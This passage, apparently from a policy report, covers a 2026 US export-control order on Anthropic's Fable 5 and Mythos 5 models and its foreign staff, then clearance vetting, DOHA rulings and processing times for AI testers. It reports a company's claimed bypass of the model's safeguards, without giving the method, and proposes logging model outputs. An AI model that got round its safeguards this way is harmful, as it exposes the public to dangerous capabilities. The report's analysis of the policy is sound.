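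Anthropic does not appear to have said how it treated its own green-card holders. It had little time to read definitions and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so it may have cut off everyone without a US passport, but that is speculation.

The order also required a licence to export the models to any destination abroad, so even an American employee in London would seem to have needed one. According to the New York Times, as cited by DW, the order could stop Anthropic's staff in Canada or Britain from using the models.

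### Licences for individual employees

An employer has to apply for a separate licence for each foreign employee it wants to give controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) warn that officials will send back any application listing more than one person. A lab with 200 foreign staff on a project would need 200 applications.

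Each application includes the person's passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing the job and the technology, and a résumé. The résumé must list place of birth, education, every job, publications and military service, and explain any gaps. Officials use it to judge whether the person might divert the technology. The bureau's policy is to approve the licence if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions, which include yearly reports on the employee's job and immigration status. The licence lapses if the visa does, and the employer no longer needs one once the employee gets a green card.

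The form also asks for the technology's code on the Commerce Control List, but the two models seem to have had none. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic was to cite Lutnick's letter in the field for additional information. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever filed an application for an employee.

The State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. They cover weapons and technical data about them. Their definition of a foreign person, in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, also leaves out permanent residents. The EAR consider only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, but Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held. The State Department's policy is to deny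 licences for Chinese nationals.

The table compares four employees working in the United States. It assumes that the technology is on the relevant control list and, for the June order, that the employee wants to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

| Employee | EAR in normal use | Order of 12 June | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with a green card | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| British citizen on a work visa | Licence only if exports to Britain need one | Licence | Licence or exemption needed |
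| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Licence if exports to China need one | Licence | Policy of denial |
| Canadian citizen born a Chinese citizen, on a work visa | Counts as Canadian | Licence | Counts as Chinese and Canadian, so the denial policy may apply |

Lutnick did not rely on the ITAR in June, but an AI lab could still become subject to those regulations by accident. Just Security argues that a model's answer can sometimes count as technical data about weapons, and a lab can't always predict which answers will.

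### The reasons for the order

Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter described it differently. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. The accounts most likely differ because Lutnick repeated the risk named in the regulation but gave no facts to support it.

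An official told Axios that Commerce had acted after another company claimed to have found a way around the model's safeguards. Later reports identified that company as Amazon. The official also said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bypass minor and refused to fix it.

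Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but the suspicion would help explain why Commerce chose a power aimed at foreign intelligence services.

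Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. The company said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of a refused request to pause, unless different officials told Anthropic different things.

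Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that does such evaluations. No such evaluation appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says.

None of the reported reasons for the order concerns Anthropic's employees. A bypass works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality, and an employee with access to Mythos 5 would not have needed one. The suspected Chinese access could concern employees if an insider was involved, but no report suggests that. The Commerce Department's order seems to cover foreign staff because the deemed-export rule makes no exception for the people who built the technology.

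### What happened inside Anthropic

Most of what is known about the staff comes from New York Times reporting that NDTV summarised. The White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to take the models down. Managers' explanations then changed several times. Some employees heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others heard that someone had found a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked in an internal message. Nearly a week later, many still did not know the reason for the order.

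Just Security states that Anthropic blocked its foreign-person employees from both models. It is not public how many people this affected, whether American staff kept internal access, or whether anyone resigned or turned down a job over it. Within hours of the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go back to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). No published figures show whether his prediction came true.

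Anthropic has also published nothing about the effect on its safety work. Some of that work could continue, because the order did not cover older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Work on the newest models must have been harder. The government wanted Anthropic to fix Fable 5's safeguards, but a foreign engineer on the safeguards team would have needed a licence to test a fix on the model. Senior technical staff were also meeting officials almost daily.

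Outside testers had the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release, is a foreign government body, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to give it access. The institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, after the controls had ended, but it is unclear what testing it could do in the second half of June.

Anthropic's foreign staff were exempted before most customers. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Commerce may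 simply have dealt with one model at a time, but it would hardly have given Anthropic's foreign staff the more capable version first if it had seen them as a serious danger.

The formal bar on foreign staff lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 for Fable 5. Both periods were too short to show what a lasting ban would do to hiring or research, since people rarely change jobs or countries in under three weeks.

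### The prospect of a wider ban

The government may have considered restricting foreign staff at other labs before Anthropic. According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. It is not known how far the proposal got or who backed it. Three days after that order, Trump's national security memorandum directed agencies to help AI companies vet personnel, which implies that some foreign staff would stay.

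Other labs took the threat seriously. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. On the night of the order, Albergotti wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that applying the same rule everywhere might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them. That overstates the effect if green-card holders are exempt, but a lab with many people on work visas would still have to rebuild some of its teams.

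The withdrawal on 30 June settled the matter only for these two models. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary process for testing models before release. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its own terms but leaves the department's older export powers in place, so a lab that declines to take part could still face a similar letter.

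### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have employed foreign staff near controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may have access to what. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A chipmaker, for example, can work out which design files need a licence for which countries, put them on a restricted server, and keep staff without a licence off that server and out of the rooms where colleagues work on the designs. Most of its foreign engineers never need those files and can do their jobs normally.

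This works because the company knows where its controlled information is. With an AI model, the information may not exist until somebody asks for it. The model an employee uses to fix a spreadsheet could also give them instructions for making something on the control list. Internal versions are a greater risk because they are typically more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. People who test models for dangerous knowledge are trying to get these answers, so if the tester is a foreign person, a successful test may be an unlicensed export.

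Just Security proposes that labs log what staff ask their models and what the models answer, much as a chipmaker would log who opened which file. The logs would deter misuse and give the company a record if it had to report a violation. But a log records a release only after it has happened. To prevent one during a test, the lab would have to filter the model's answers or restrict who may run the test. Filtering would spoil a test meant to find out what the model knows, so for the most sensitive evaluations the lab would have to restrict who runs them. The burden would therefore fall mainly on safety staff, even if most employees never noticed the plan.

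The problem may be smaller than it looks, because the EAR do not cover most published information or the results of fundamental research. A model that repeats a textbook does not release controlled information. It is less clear whether the EAR cover a working method that a model puts together from a hundred published papers, none of which contains it, and a company lawyer would probably advise caution.

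A plan of this kind could not have kept Anthropic's foreign staff at work in June, because Lutnick's order applied to access to the models, so even a harmless answer required a licence. But a company with a plan already has a list of which employees are foreign persons under export law, and could use it to keep everyone else working, including green-card holders.

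## How a person is investigated and judged for a clearance

A US citizen with a sponsor still has to get through a background investigation and then adjudication, the decision to grant or refuse the clearance. Every federal agency uses the same criteria, so an AI researcher who needs to see one set of test results must meet the same criteria as a new CIA officer.

### From the questionnaire to the decision

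The applicant first fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks for roughly ten years of addresses and jobs, and for details of relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators check the answers against police, credit, employment and education records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. They may also collect public social media posts under a directive listed in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance*.

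Most applicants never take a polygraph, but the NSA and the CIA use them, so a researcher who needed to see the NSA's hacking tests might have to take one. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, set the criteria that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all agencies. They bar officials from refusing a clearance only because an examiner thought the polygraph charts showed deception. Officials can use anything the applicant admits during the test, and refusing to take it normally ends the application.

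An adjudicator then uses the file to decide whether to grant the clearance. DCSA does this for most Pentagon staff and contractors, while the intelligence agencies judge their own employees. For Top Secret cases in 2026, adjudication has taken longer on average than the investigation, according to ClearanceJobs.

Meanwhile, the agency may grant an interim clearance based on the questionnaire and some early checks. A government progress report, *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY25-Q4 & FY26-Q1)*, estimates that about 80 percent of vetted workers can start on a preliminary decision, though that figure covers all personnel vetting, not only clearances. Interim access carries some risk. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, Jones's compilation of official figures, reports that of 486 contractors whom the Pentagon refused clearances in 2017, 165 had already received interim clearances. Of those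 165, 151 had problems that they had not disclosed and the early checks had missed.

People are vetted for as long as they hold a clearance. Under "continuous vetting", automated systems search their criminal, financial and other records, and they must report events such as foreign travel. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reported that DCSA had replaced contractors' periodic reinvestigations with an updated questionnaire every five years.

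When a clearance holder changes agencies, the new agency is supposed to accept the existing clearance, a principle known as reciprocity. The new agency may still have to decide separately whether the person is fit for the job. According to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, guidance from September 2025 lets agencies base more of those decisions on the earlier clearance. A tester who moved from CAISI to the NSA could still face a polygraph that the first job did not require.

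### The whole-person test

ODNI's criteria consist of 13 guidelines, lettered A to M. Each describes a concern, the facts that could raise it and the facts that could reduce it enough to allow a clearance. The adjudicator then considers the person as a whole, weighing nine factors such as the seriousness of any conduct, how long ago it happened, the person's age at the time and the potential for coercion. The adjudicator can grant access only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with US interests.

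One guideline can be enough for a refusal, so the test involves less balancing than its name suggests. An applicant with an excellent record on twelve of the thirteen guidelines can still fail on the remaining one without having done anything wrong.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers the danger that someone will help a foreign country, willingly or under pressure. Contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague counts against an applicant if it creates a "heightened risk", which depends heavily on the country. Judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hear contractors' cases and publish their decisions without names. DOHA places a "very heavy burden" on applicants with relatives in a hostile country, and it treats China as hostile.

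In July, administrative judge Harvey (2026) applied that burden to a mechanical engineer in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*. The engineer had an American doctorate, had been a US citizen since 2022 and had given up his Chinese citizenship. His wife and three daughters were also US citizens, and his supervisor called him one of the company's top employees. But he spoke once or twice a week to his parents in China, a retired hospital desk clerk and a former government clerk disabled by a stroke. Harvey found no sign of disloyalty but refused the clearance because the Chinese government could put pressure on the engineer through his parents, for example by stopping a pension. His wife's parents did not raise the same concern because they had moved to the United States and held green cards.

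The concern also applies to people with no foreign background of their own. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant spoke no Chinese, but his wife had grown up in China. To help his application, she had cut her video calls with her parents from every week or two to about once a month. A judge granted the clearance, partly because he thought her contact was minimal. The Appeal Board reversed the decision, reasoning that she still cared about her parents as much as before, even though she called them less often.

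A real break with a relative counts in an applicant's favor. Dorsey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-02148*, cleared a Jordanian-born man who had not spoken to his father in Jordan since 2022 and whose other close relatives lived in the United States. Jordan's status as a US partner also helped his case.

Guideline C (foreign preference) covers acts that favour another country over the United States. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone, but hiding a foreign passport or taking a job with a foreign government can. Guideline L (outside activities) covers outside work that might conflict with the duty to protect secrets, including unpaid work for any organisation, American or foreign, that publishes on defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology". Read literally, this would cover a volunteer post at many AI policy think tanks. Such a post gives officials a reason to ask questions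 but does not automatically bar the applicant. A security office can resolve the concern by finding no conflict, or the applicant can resolve it by giving up the post when told of one.

The most useful precedent for academics is Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*. The applicant, a Spanish-born professor at a leading American university, had founded US companies with two of his former doctoral students, both Chinese nationals. He had also advised Spanish companies and research institutes, some run or funded by the Spanish government. Hale granted the clearance. The professor had disclosed these ties, one former student had left the first company, and the other had reduced the professor's role in the second. Hale also counted the professor's resignations from two Spanish boards in his favor, even though he resigned only after the hearing.

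This differs from the Appeal Board's treatment of the wife's phone calls because resigning from a board ends the conflict of interest, whereas calling a parent less often leaves the parent just as exposed to pressure. Two earlier decisions follow the same pattern. Harvey (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01091*, accepted an applicant's explanation of her outside activities but refused her a clearance because of foreign influence. Benson (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-01584*, resolved a concern about foreign preference but refused the applicant because of her parents, her sister and a family business in Taiwan.

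**Drugs.** The Bond Amendment, a federal law that agencies cannot waive, bars them from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Past use is not automatically disqualifying, and it matters less if it was rare or long ago. Applicants can strengthen their case by staying off drugs and signing a promise to continue. *DNI Guidance on Marijuana Use* (Heelan, 2022) summarises a December 2021 memo to agencies, which states that past recreational cannabis use may be relevant but is not decisive.

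In April 2026 the Justice Department moved some medical cannabis to a less restricted legal category. Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) explains that current use still disqualifies a person from a clearance, even where state law allows it, because Guideline H covers drugs in all five federal categories.

**Money.** Guideline F is mainly about unpaid debts and taxes, because people in financial trouble may be tempted to sell secrets. It also covers wealth that an applicant cannot explain. Someone who made a fortune from an AI company's shares should be able to explain it with pay and tax records. Large investments in foreign companies fall under the foreign influence guideline instead. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), officials also discourage investment in cannabis businesses, but they presume that someone who holds such shares through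 an ordinary mutual fund did so unknowingly.

Guideline M, which covers unauthorised access to computer systems, may also affect some AI researchers. A tester who broke into a system with the owner's permission should have no difficulty, but one who broke in uninvited to prove a point might have trouble.

### An example applicant

A hypothetical applicant is a safety researcher whose company is sponsoring her for a Top Secret clearance. She came to the US from China for a doctorate and became a citizen in 2021. She calls her retired parents in China every week and has written papers with researchers at British and Chinese universities. She used cannabis occasionally in California, where state law allowed it, and stopped three years ago.

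| Fact | Why it raises concern | What would help | Likely result at a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents in China | The Chinese government could press her through them | Parents settle in the United States, or a long and real estrangement | Refusal |
| British co-authors | Foreign professional contacts | Disclosure; published work | Resolved in her favour |
| Chinese co-authors | The same, in a country that seeks US technology | Finished projects; no shared money or business | Uncertain |
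| Past cannabis use | It was illegal under federal law | Disclosure, abstinence and a signed promise | Probably resolved in her favour |

Her cannabis use is a less serious problem than it looks. In the Appeal Board case above, the judge also resolved a drug concern in the applicant's favour, and the government did not challenge that part. Hakamaa, a former security specialist who reviewed DOHA's 2025 cases, found that drug refusals usually involved people who had failed to disclose their use or said they meant to continue. Leaving it off the form would turn a minor problem into a serious one, because deliberate omission raises a separate concern about honesty.

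The co-authors are harder to judge. Hale accepted that a leading scientist will always have foreign contacts, and joint papers usually create weaker ties than joint companies. But his professor had no family in China, and Hale stressed that difference. A co-author at a university with close links to the Chinese military would probably cause far more trouble than one in an ordinary computer science department.

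Her parents are the main obstacle. Her case is similar to the engineer's and to an older one, *ISCR Case No. 15-00528* (Rivera, 2016), in which a woman who had been a citizen since 2012 lost because of frequent contact with her parents in China. Calling her parents less often would not help our applicant, but her chances would be much better if they moved to the United States.

Even so, a refusal is not certain. DOHA publishes only the cases that reach it, so nobody outside the government knows how often DCSA clears people with parents in China without a dispute. The published decisions show what would probably happen if DCSA objected, but not how likely it is to object.

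### How often agencies refuse

Refusal is rare for most applicants. Jones reports that DCSA's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 percent. That rate is only a rough guide, because the total includes decisions unrelated to classified information and alerts about people who already had clearances.

Intelligence agencies refuse a larger share of applicants than the Pentagon does. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which ODNI published rates by named agency, the CIA refused 8.5 percent of new applicants and the NSA refused 6.1 percent. The NSA also revoked 2.3 percent of the clearances it reviewed. An earlier report, covered by C4ISRNET (2015), had put the NSA's refusal rate at 9.2 percent. These figures are old, but they are more relevant to AI testing than the Pentagon-wide rate because the NSA has a role in that testing.

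There seems to be no public count of applicants who withdraw. Some agencies also drop people before the clearance decision. The FBI's refusal rate for 2015 was only 0.1 percent, partly because it removes some applicants at an earlier suitability check and does not count them as clearance denials. Newer data might not help much, because GAO, Congress's audit office, found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed from seven agencies was unreliable.

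Most clearance refusals involve financial problems. Of the 486 contractors refused in 2017, 378 had financial problems, 66 had drug concerns and 33 had foreign influence concerns, with some people counted under several headings. Hakamaa found a similar pattern in 627 cases from 2025, where financial issues outnumbered all the others combined. Foreign ties could still be a major obstacle for the people who have them. Most applicants probably have no close relatives in a hostile country, so foreign influence would account for a small share of refusals even if nearly everyone with such relatives were refused.

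### Differences by national origin

Like the 1995 order, ODNI's guidelines prohibit discrimination by national origin, but they also require adjudicators to consider where an applicant's foreign contacts live. The best evidence on how this works in practice is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2019 article *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans*, which used more than 26,000 DOHA decisions, 2,965 of them concerning foreign influence or foreign preference.

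| Country of the applicant's ties | Refused, 2000–2009 | Refused, 2010–October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 61% |
| All other countries | 44% | 34% |
| Iran | 64% | 48% |
| Russia | 52% | 45% |

The change for China is large and in the opposite direction from the change for Iran and Russia. These refusal rates cover only disputed cases, not everyone with ties to China, and they group applicants by where their ties are rather than where they were born. The change for China could reflect prejudice, a change in the threat, or both, since US officials became much more worried about Chinese espionage over the same period.

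Ties to an allied country can also count heavily against an applicant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process* cites a lawyer's count of 47 Israel-related DOHA cases from 1996 to early 2006, 29 of which ended in a refusal.

A Pentagon study found that neither region of birth nor citizenship at birth was clearly linked to worse results in the clearance process among sailors, marines and reservists. Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023), in *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security*, examined records on 976,858 people who worked for the Navy Department, including its contractors, but had birthplace data only for the 551,352 people in that group.

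The two findings can both be right. Lo and colleagues placed everyone born in Asia in one group, so including people from the Philippines or South Korea could hide a problem specific to China. They also looked at birthplace, whereas DOHA's decisions depend mostly on where relatives live now. Their birthplace analysis left out contractors, who would include most AI company staff with clearances. RAND found that agencies did not record applicants' race and so could not measure any racial gap. Its *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* recommends that they start collecting this data.

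These figures don't include people who never applied. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that some clearance lawyers had stopped taking Chinese American clients because they expected to lose. Researchers who hear that they are likely to be refused may not apply, and a company may prefer to sponsor a colleague with a simpler background. If the people most likely to be refused never apply, the refusal rates understate how many people the system excludes.

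### Appeals and the limits of court review

When DCSA intends to deny a contractor a clearance, it sends a "statement of reasons" listing its concerns. The applicant can reply in writing and ask for a hearing before a DOHA judge, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* (2026) also describes a video meeting with DCSA, where people can add to their written reply before the agency makes a final decision.

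At the hearing, the government needs only "substantial evidence" of a problem, a lower standard than showing the problem is more likely than not. The applicant must then show that granting the clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest. Either side can appeal the decision to the Appeal Board, which looks for errors but does not rehear the case.

In foreign influence cases, appeals have tended to favour the government. One lawyer quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence and Security Clearance Determinations* wrote in 2006 that the appeal board "will assuredly affirm" a refusal based on foreign connections. In February 2026 the board reversed two grants of clearance within ten days, one involving relatives in China and the other involving relatives in Taiwan.

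Courts offer little help after that. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. It reasoned that the president, as commander in chief, controls access to secrets, and that outsiders are poorly placed to predict whether someone will protect those secrets. The Court left room for Congress to authorize such review.

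Lower courts have generally applied the same reasoning to their own power of review. Judges may still consider whether an agency followed its own procedures, and sometimes whether it violated the Constitution, but they will not normally decide whether an applicant deserved a clearance. This makes it hard for holders to challenge a revocation they believe was punishment for criticising the government.

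### Is the standard too cautious?

The Egan decision states the cautious view that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". A wrongly refused applicant loses a job or a project, but a wrongly cleared one could expose agents or give away methods that took years to develop, and the government may not find out until much later. Adjudicators also can't wait for proof, because they are predicting the behavior of someone who has usually done nothing wrong. The threat from China is also real. In the engineer's case, Harvey noted that about 80 percent of federal economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

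Critics dispute the idea that hostile governments recruit spies by threatening their relatives. A 2017 Pentagon-sponsored study of 141 Americans convicted of espionage and related crimes between 1980 and 2015, cited by Bloomberg Businessweek, found that coercion was not a strong motive in any of the cases. Of the 22 people convicted of spying for China, at least 12 were not ethnic Chinese, according to a retired federal official.

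This is a serious but not decisive problem for the coercion argument. The record covers only spies who were caught and, as with non-citizens, it leaves out many of the people in question because agencies have long refused them access. Still, if at least half of China's known American spies had no Chinese ancestry, checks on family in China would probably have missed many of them.

Mistakes can also be slow to correct. Wei Su, an Army scientist born in China, had held a Top Secret clearance for 24 years when the Pentagon revoked it in 2016. Investigators had questioned how his family paid for five holidays in ten years on a household income of $270,000, and whether a $34,000 deposit, which was a government relocation payment, was criminal money. The final case against him rested on a claim, based on errors in the investigators' own reports, that he had hidden contacts with two former classmates.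 The Pentagon withdrew its findings only after he had retired.

For AI testing, the most important weakness may be that the ordinary clearance test gives almost no weight to how much the government needs someone. Harvey accepted that the engineer was a "great asset to the United States", but this did not change the result. ODNI's guidelines allow a waiver when the benefit of clearing someone "clearly outweighs" the security concerns. They also allow conditional clearances with extra monitoring, but Jones reports that DCSA's programme for these covers only five guidelines, which do not include foreign influence. An agency that badly wanted an expert with parents in China would therefore probably have to justify a waiver.

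## How long clearances take and what the wait costs

Even applicants whose files raise no concerns wait months for a clearance. In September 2026, DCSA put the average wait for contractors, a group that would include most AI company staff, at 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, Top Secret cases take an average of 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

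Figures for the whole government are much lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, projects averages of 146 days for Top Secret and 82 for Secret in April to June 2026. But these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and include government employees, who seem to wait less than contractors.

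### From the 2018 backlog to 2026

In March 2017 a Top Secret clearance took more than 450 days, according to Security Magazine's *Background Check Backlog Leads to Challenges for Government Job-Seekers* (2017). The backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026), Overbaugh's testimony to Congress as DCSA's acting director. ExecutiveGov reported that Top Secret cases averaged 135 days in the third quarter of 2020, down from 305 the year before.

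The improvement did not last. DCSA's director told The Cipher Brief that by 2024 the agency was receiving 10,000 to 11,000 new applications a week. In September of that year it had just over 290,000 cases pending. That number fell to a record low of about 100,000 in January 2026, then started to rise again.

The table gives the council's figures for recent quarters. The times run from start to decision and cover the fastest 90 percent of cases across the government.

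| Quarter | Investigations pending at DCSA | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 259,000 | 183 days | 96 days |
| January–March 2025 | 215,000 | 206 days | 122 days |
| July–September 2025 | 162,000 | 220 days | 109 days |
| January–March 2026 | 101,000 | 148 days | 85 days |
| April–June 2026 | 121,000 | 146 days (projected) | 82 days (projected) |

(Overbaugh's number for September 2024 is higher than the council's, probably because the two count different kinds of case.)

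In the year to September 2025, the backlog shrank by more than a third while Top Secret times got longer. The two can happen together because each average covers the cases officials closed that quarter, so it rises when DCSA works through its oldest files. Published times therefore lag behind what a new applicant will face, and they may not reflect the growth in the backlog since March for some time.

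### How officials produce the figures

Congress set the "fastest 90 percent" standard in 2004, and agencies reported on that basis for two decades. In 2026 the council began publishing investigation times for all cases as well. In April to June, DCSA's high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, averaged 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. For both numbers to be right, the tenth of cases that the old method ignored must have averaged

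(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days.

That is seven months for the investigation alone, before an adjudicator opens the file.

Even the 90 percent figures were unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 42 timeliness statistics from one quarter of 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, mostly because of one mistake at DCSA. The agency should have removed the slowest tenth of cases overall and measured every phase on the rest. It also removed the slowest cases separately for each phase, which made the phases look shorter than they were. DCSA did this from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2024, so the sharp improvement in 2020 may be somewhat overstated.

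GAO found that official processing times also started only when the applicant submitted the form, which left out 3 to 10 days for filling it in and another 2 to 5 for correcting any mistakes. ODNI planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026.

The published averages also leave out some of the longer waits. An applicant first needs a job offer and a sponsor, according to RAND's guide for applicants. Contractors who work for intelligence agencies complain that their cases typically sit for several months before anyone starts them, according to an undated guide from ClearanceJobs. Taking a polygraph, being admitted to a compartment and getting a desk in an approved room can add more time.

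Nobody outside the government can say with any confidence how long the NSA takes to process a clearance, which matters for anyone who needs one to see the agency's hacking tests. GAO cites a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general, which found that several of the seven intelligence organisations it examined had not recorded their processing times accurately.

### What causes the backlog

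The 2018 peak goes back to 2014, when the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran background checks, dropped its largest contractor, USIS. The loss of investigators took years to make up. DCSA's problems now seem to have more to do with its tools and management. At the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026), Overbaugh said staff were using technology he thought dated from the 1980s and some managers were too comfortable with the status quo.

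The replacement computer system, National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is years late. The Pentagon began work on it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It now expects to complete development in fiscal 2027 and retire the old systems in 2028. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony on behalf of GAO, put spending on the new and old systems at $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, with another $2.2 billion to come by 2031. Officials want NBIS to decide simple cases automatically, which would give adjudicators more time for difficult ones.

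Demand also comes in surges. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) attributes the latest rise partly to requests from the military and to seasonal hiring. Another cause is continuous vetting of people who already hold clearances. Czyz reported that it produced about 30,000 alerts per quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 by mid-2025. Some alerts need an investigator, and the number of those cases waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026. The supplement reports a total backlog of more than 152,000, apparently including some of this work that the main report leaves out.

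Budget disputes can also delay contractors' clearances. During the 2025 government shutdown, DCSA forecast that contractor investigations would be delayed even after normal operations resumed, according to a Federal News Network report copied to a clearance forum.

Clearances take longer for people with complicated foreign histories, so the average time is a poor guide for many AI researchers. A researcher who studied in Beijing and worked in Zurich before moving to Boston has records and acquaintances in three countries, and investigators may get little help in at least one of them. The adjudicator then has to assess every close foreign relative. Such cases probably make up a good part of the slowest tenth of cases, but the government does not publish processing times by foreign ties.

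For contractors, the bottleneck has moved to adjudication. ClearanceJobs' *how long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reported in March that total Top Secret times had fallen to 227 days for the fastest 90 percent, but that adjudication was taking longer. Even if DCSA completed every investigation immediately, a contractor would still wait almost five months for a Top Secret clearance.

### What Trusted Workforce 2.0 has changed

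Trusted Workforce 2.0 is the government's overhaul of personnel vetting. The council launched it in March 2018 and planned to finish by the end of fiscal 2026, but has since moved the date to 2028.

The reform's biggest completed change is the switch from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting. DCSA stopped offering almost all reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, which should free investigators for new applicants, although alerts from continuous vetting have taken up some of that time. Automated adjudication of simple cases has reached 39 of 68 agencies. Other parts of the reform have barely started. The FBI became the first agency to investigate under the new standards in April 2026, and DCSA had collected only a little over 300 of the new, simpler questionnaires by the end of June.

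Investigations have become faster. The average time for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases fell from 157 days in July–September 2025 to 67 days in April–June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers January to March, called investigation speeds the best in over a decade. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reform, because federal agencies were cutting staff in 2025 and presumably sponsored fewer new people, and the backlog grew by a fifth once demand recovered.

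The council rates its progress on speed as "Fair". Its targets are 75 days from start to decision for Top Secret and 40 for Secret, about half the current government-wide times. DCSA's *Strategic Execution Plan* proposes to make virtual interviews the default and sort cases by risk so that adjudicators spend less effort on easy ones.

DCSA is also trying AI. An official quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, described using it for "little tiny decisions" that go to a human. The "months to hours" in the headline can only refer to parts of the process, since three months later DCSA reported an average of 243 days for contractors.

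### What a few thousand AI staff would add

In a queue of fairly stable size,

average wait = cases pending ÷ cases completed per day.

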